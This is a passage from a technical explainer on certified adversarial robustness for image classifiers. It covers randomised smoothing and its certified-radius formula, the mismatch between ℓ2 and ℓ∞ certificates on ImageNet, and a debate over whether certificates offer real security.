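| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% / 18.18% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 14.79% / 9.54% | 28.17% / 13.96% |

SortNet is better at 8/255, where it certifies almost five points more at the same standard accuracy and needs no branch and bound. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this ε. At the smaller values of ε, SortNet is far behind, and on downscaled ImageNet its standard accuracy is about half that of CC-Dist. So the success of Lipschitz bounds on full ImageNet does not carry over to the ℓ∞ setting.

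### Randomised smoothing

The second method leaves the network as it is and changes how it is used. To classify an image, randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Moving the image slightly changes the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, so a large majority cannot disappear at once. The certified radius in ℓ2 norm is

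r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower confidence limit on the winning class's share, and p₂ is an upper confidence limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −2.33, which gives a radius of 0.58. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1 instead, the radius falls to 0.32.

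Because the formula uses only the network's outputs, it works with almost any architecture. The bounds do not loosen with depth, and training needs only noisy images. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied it to a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on full-resolution ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed network had a standard accuracy of 67% and certified 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5.

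Randomized smoothing moves most of the computation from training to prediction. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti. Using fewer copies makes p₁ less certain, so the certified radius is smaller. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the largest radius that can be certified with σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error is 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. The copies are independent, so extra graphics cards shorten the wait. Lipschitz-bounded networks can be ten times as fast or more, according to Cullen and colleagues, but the approach works with fewer architectures and often certifies smaller radii.

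A smoothing certificate also holds only with high probability, and it covers the smoothed classifier, not a single pass through the network.

### Why the ImageNet results cannot be ranked

The 49% for smoothing and the 14% for certified training with intervals are not directly comparable, because they refer to different images and differently shaped perturbation regions. An ℓ∞ limit allows every value in the image to change by a little. An ℓ2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change in a few values or a tiny change in all of them.

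On a full-resolution image, changing all 150,528 values by one brightness step (1/255) gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, three times the radius of 0.5. A smoothing certificate at that radius therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only a third of a step. It covers one-step changes to about 16,000 values, compared with 1,296 for the LiResNet certificate. But the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also allows one value to move by half the range from black to white, which an ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 does not cover. Neither the ℓ2 region nor the ℓ∞ region contains the other, so robustness in one does not guarantee robustness in the other.

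Converting between them requires taking a region small enough to fit inside the other, which gives up most of the certificate. Smoothing could in principle use other noise to target ℓ∞ changes directly, but Shi and colleagues cite several papers that found fundamental limits on this for high-dimensional inputs. Interval methods therefore remain relevant for ℓ∞ certificates, even though smoothing works at a much larger scale.

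### What a certificate is worth

Cullen and colleagues question how much security any of these certificates provides. In their view, a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, not whether the current answer is right. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, yet every input it sees can be certified. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate if it lies far enough inside the wrong class, so a user cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has altered the image.

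Cullen and colleagues add two practical concerns. A user who hears that a system is "certified" may drop other protections, although the guarantee does not cover rotations or many other attacks. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where adversarial examples cannot be, which narrows the search for them. The researchers warn that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security" and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

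The best reply starts from the definition's guarantee that an attack within the limit cannot change a certified answer. If an attacker changes an image by at most ε and the network certifies the altered image at the same ε, the original lies inside the certified region and would have received the same answer. Any error would therefore have occurred without the attack, whether or not the user can detect the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker stays within the limit.

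An attacker who forges a certificate must exceed the limit ε. If the network certifies the original image as "cat" and the altered image as "dog", both at radius ε, the two certified regions cannot overlap, so the images must differ by more than 2ε in some pixel, a change that no certificate at radius ε covers.

Certified accuracy also avoids the objection about wrong answers, because it counts only correctly classified images. It measures how often bounded attacks must fail on images like those in the test set, and no one has to inspect a certificate when the classifier is used. The concern about attackers learning from certificates is also weaker here, since the guarantee already holds against an attacker who knows all the weights and could run the verifier independently.

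The reply does not address whether real attackers respect the limit. An ε of 1/255 is a single brightness step, and an attacker has little reason to stop there. A certificate is most useful when something outside the network limits the change, as with sensor noise of a known range. Cullen and colleagues are right that the word "certified" suggests broader protection. Even against an attacker who stays within the limit, the best certified network for downscaled ImageNet guarantees a correct answer on only about one image in seven.
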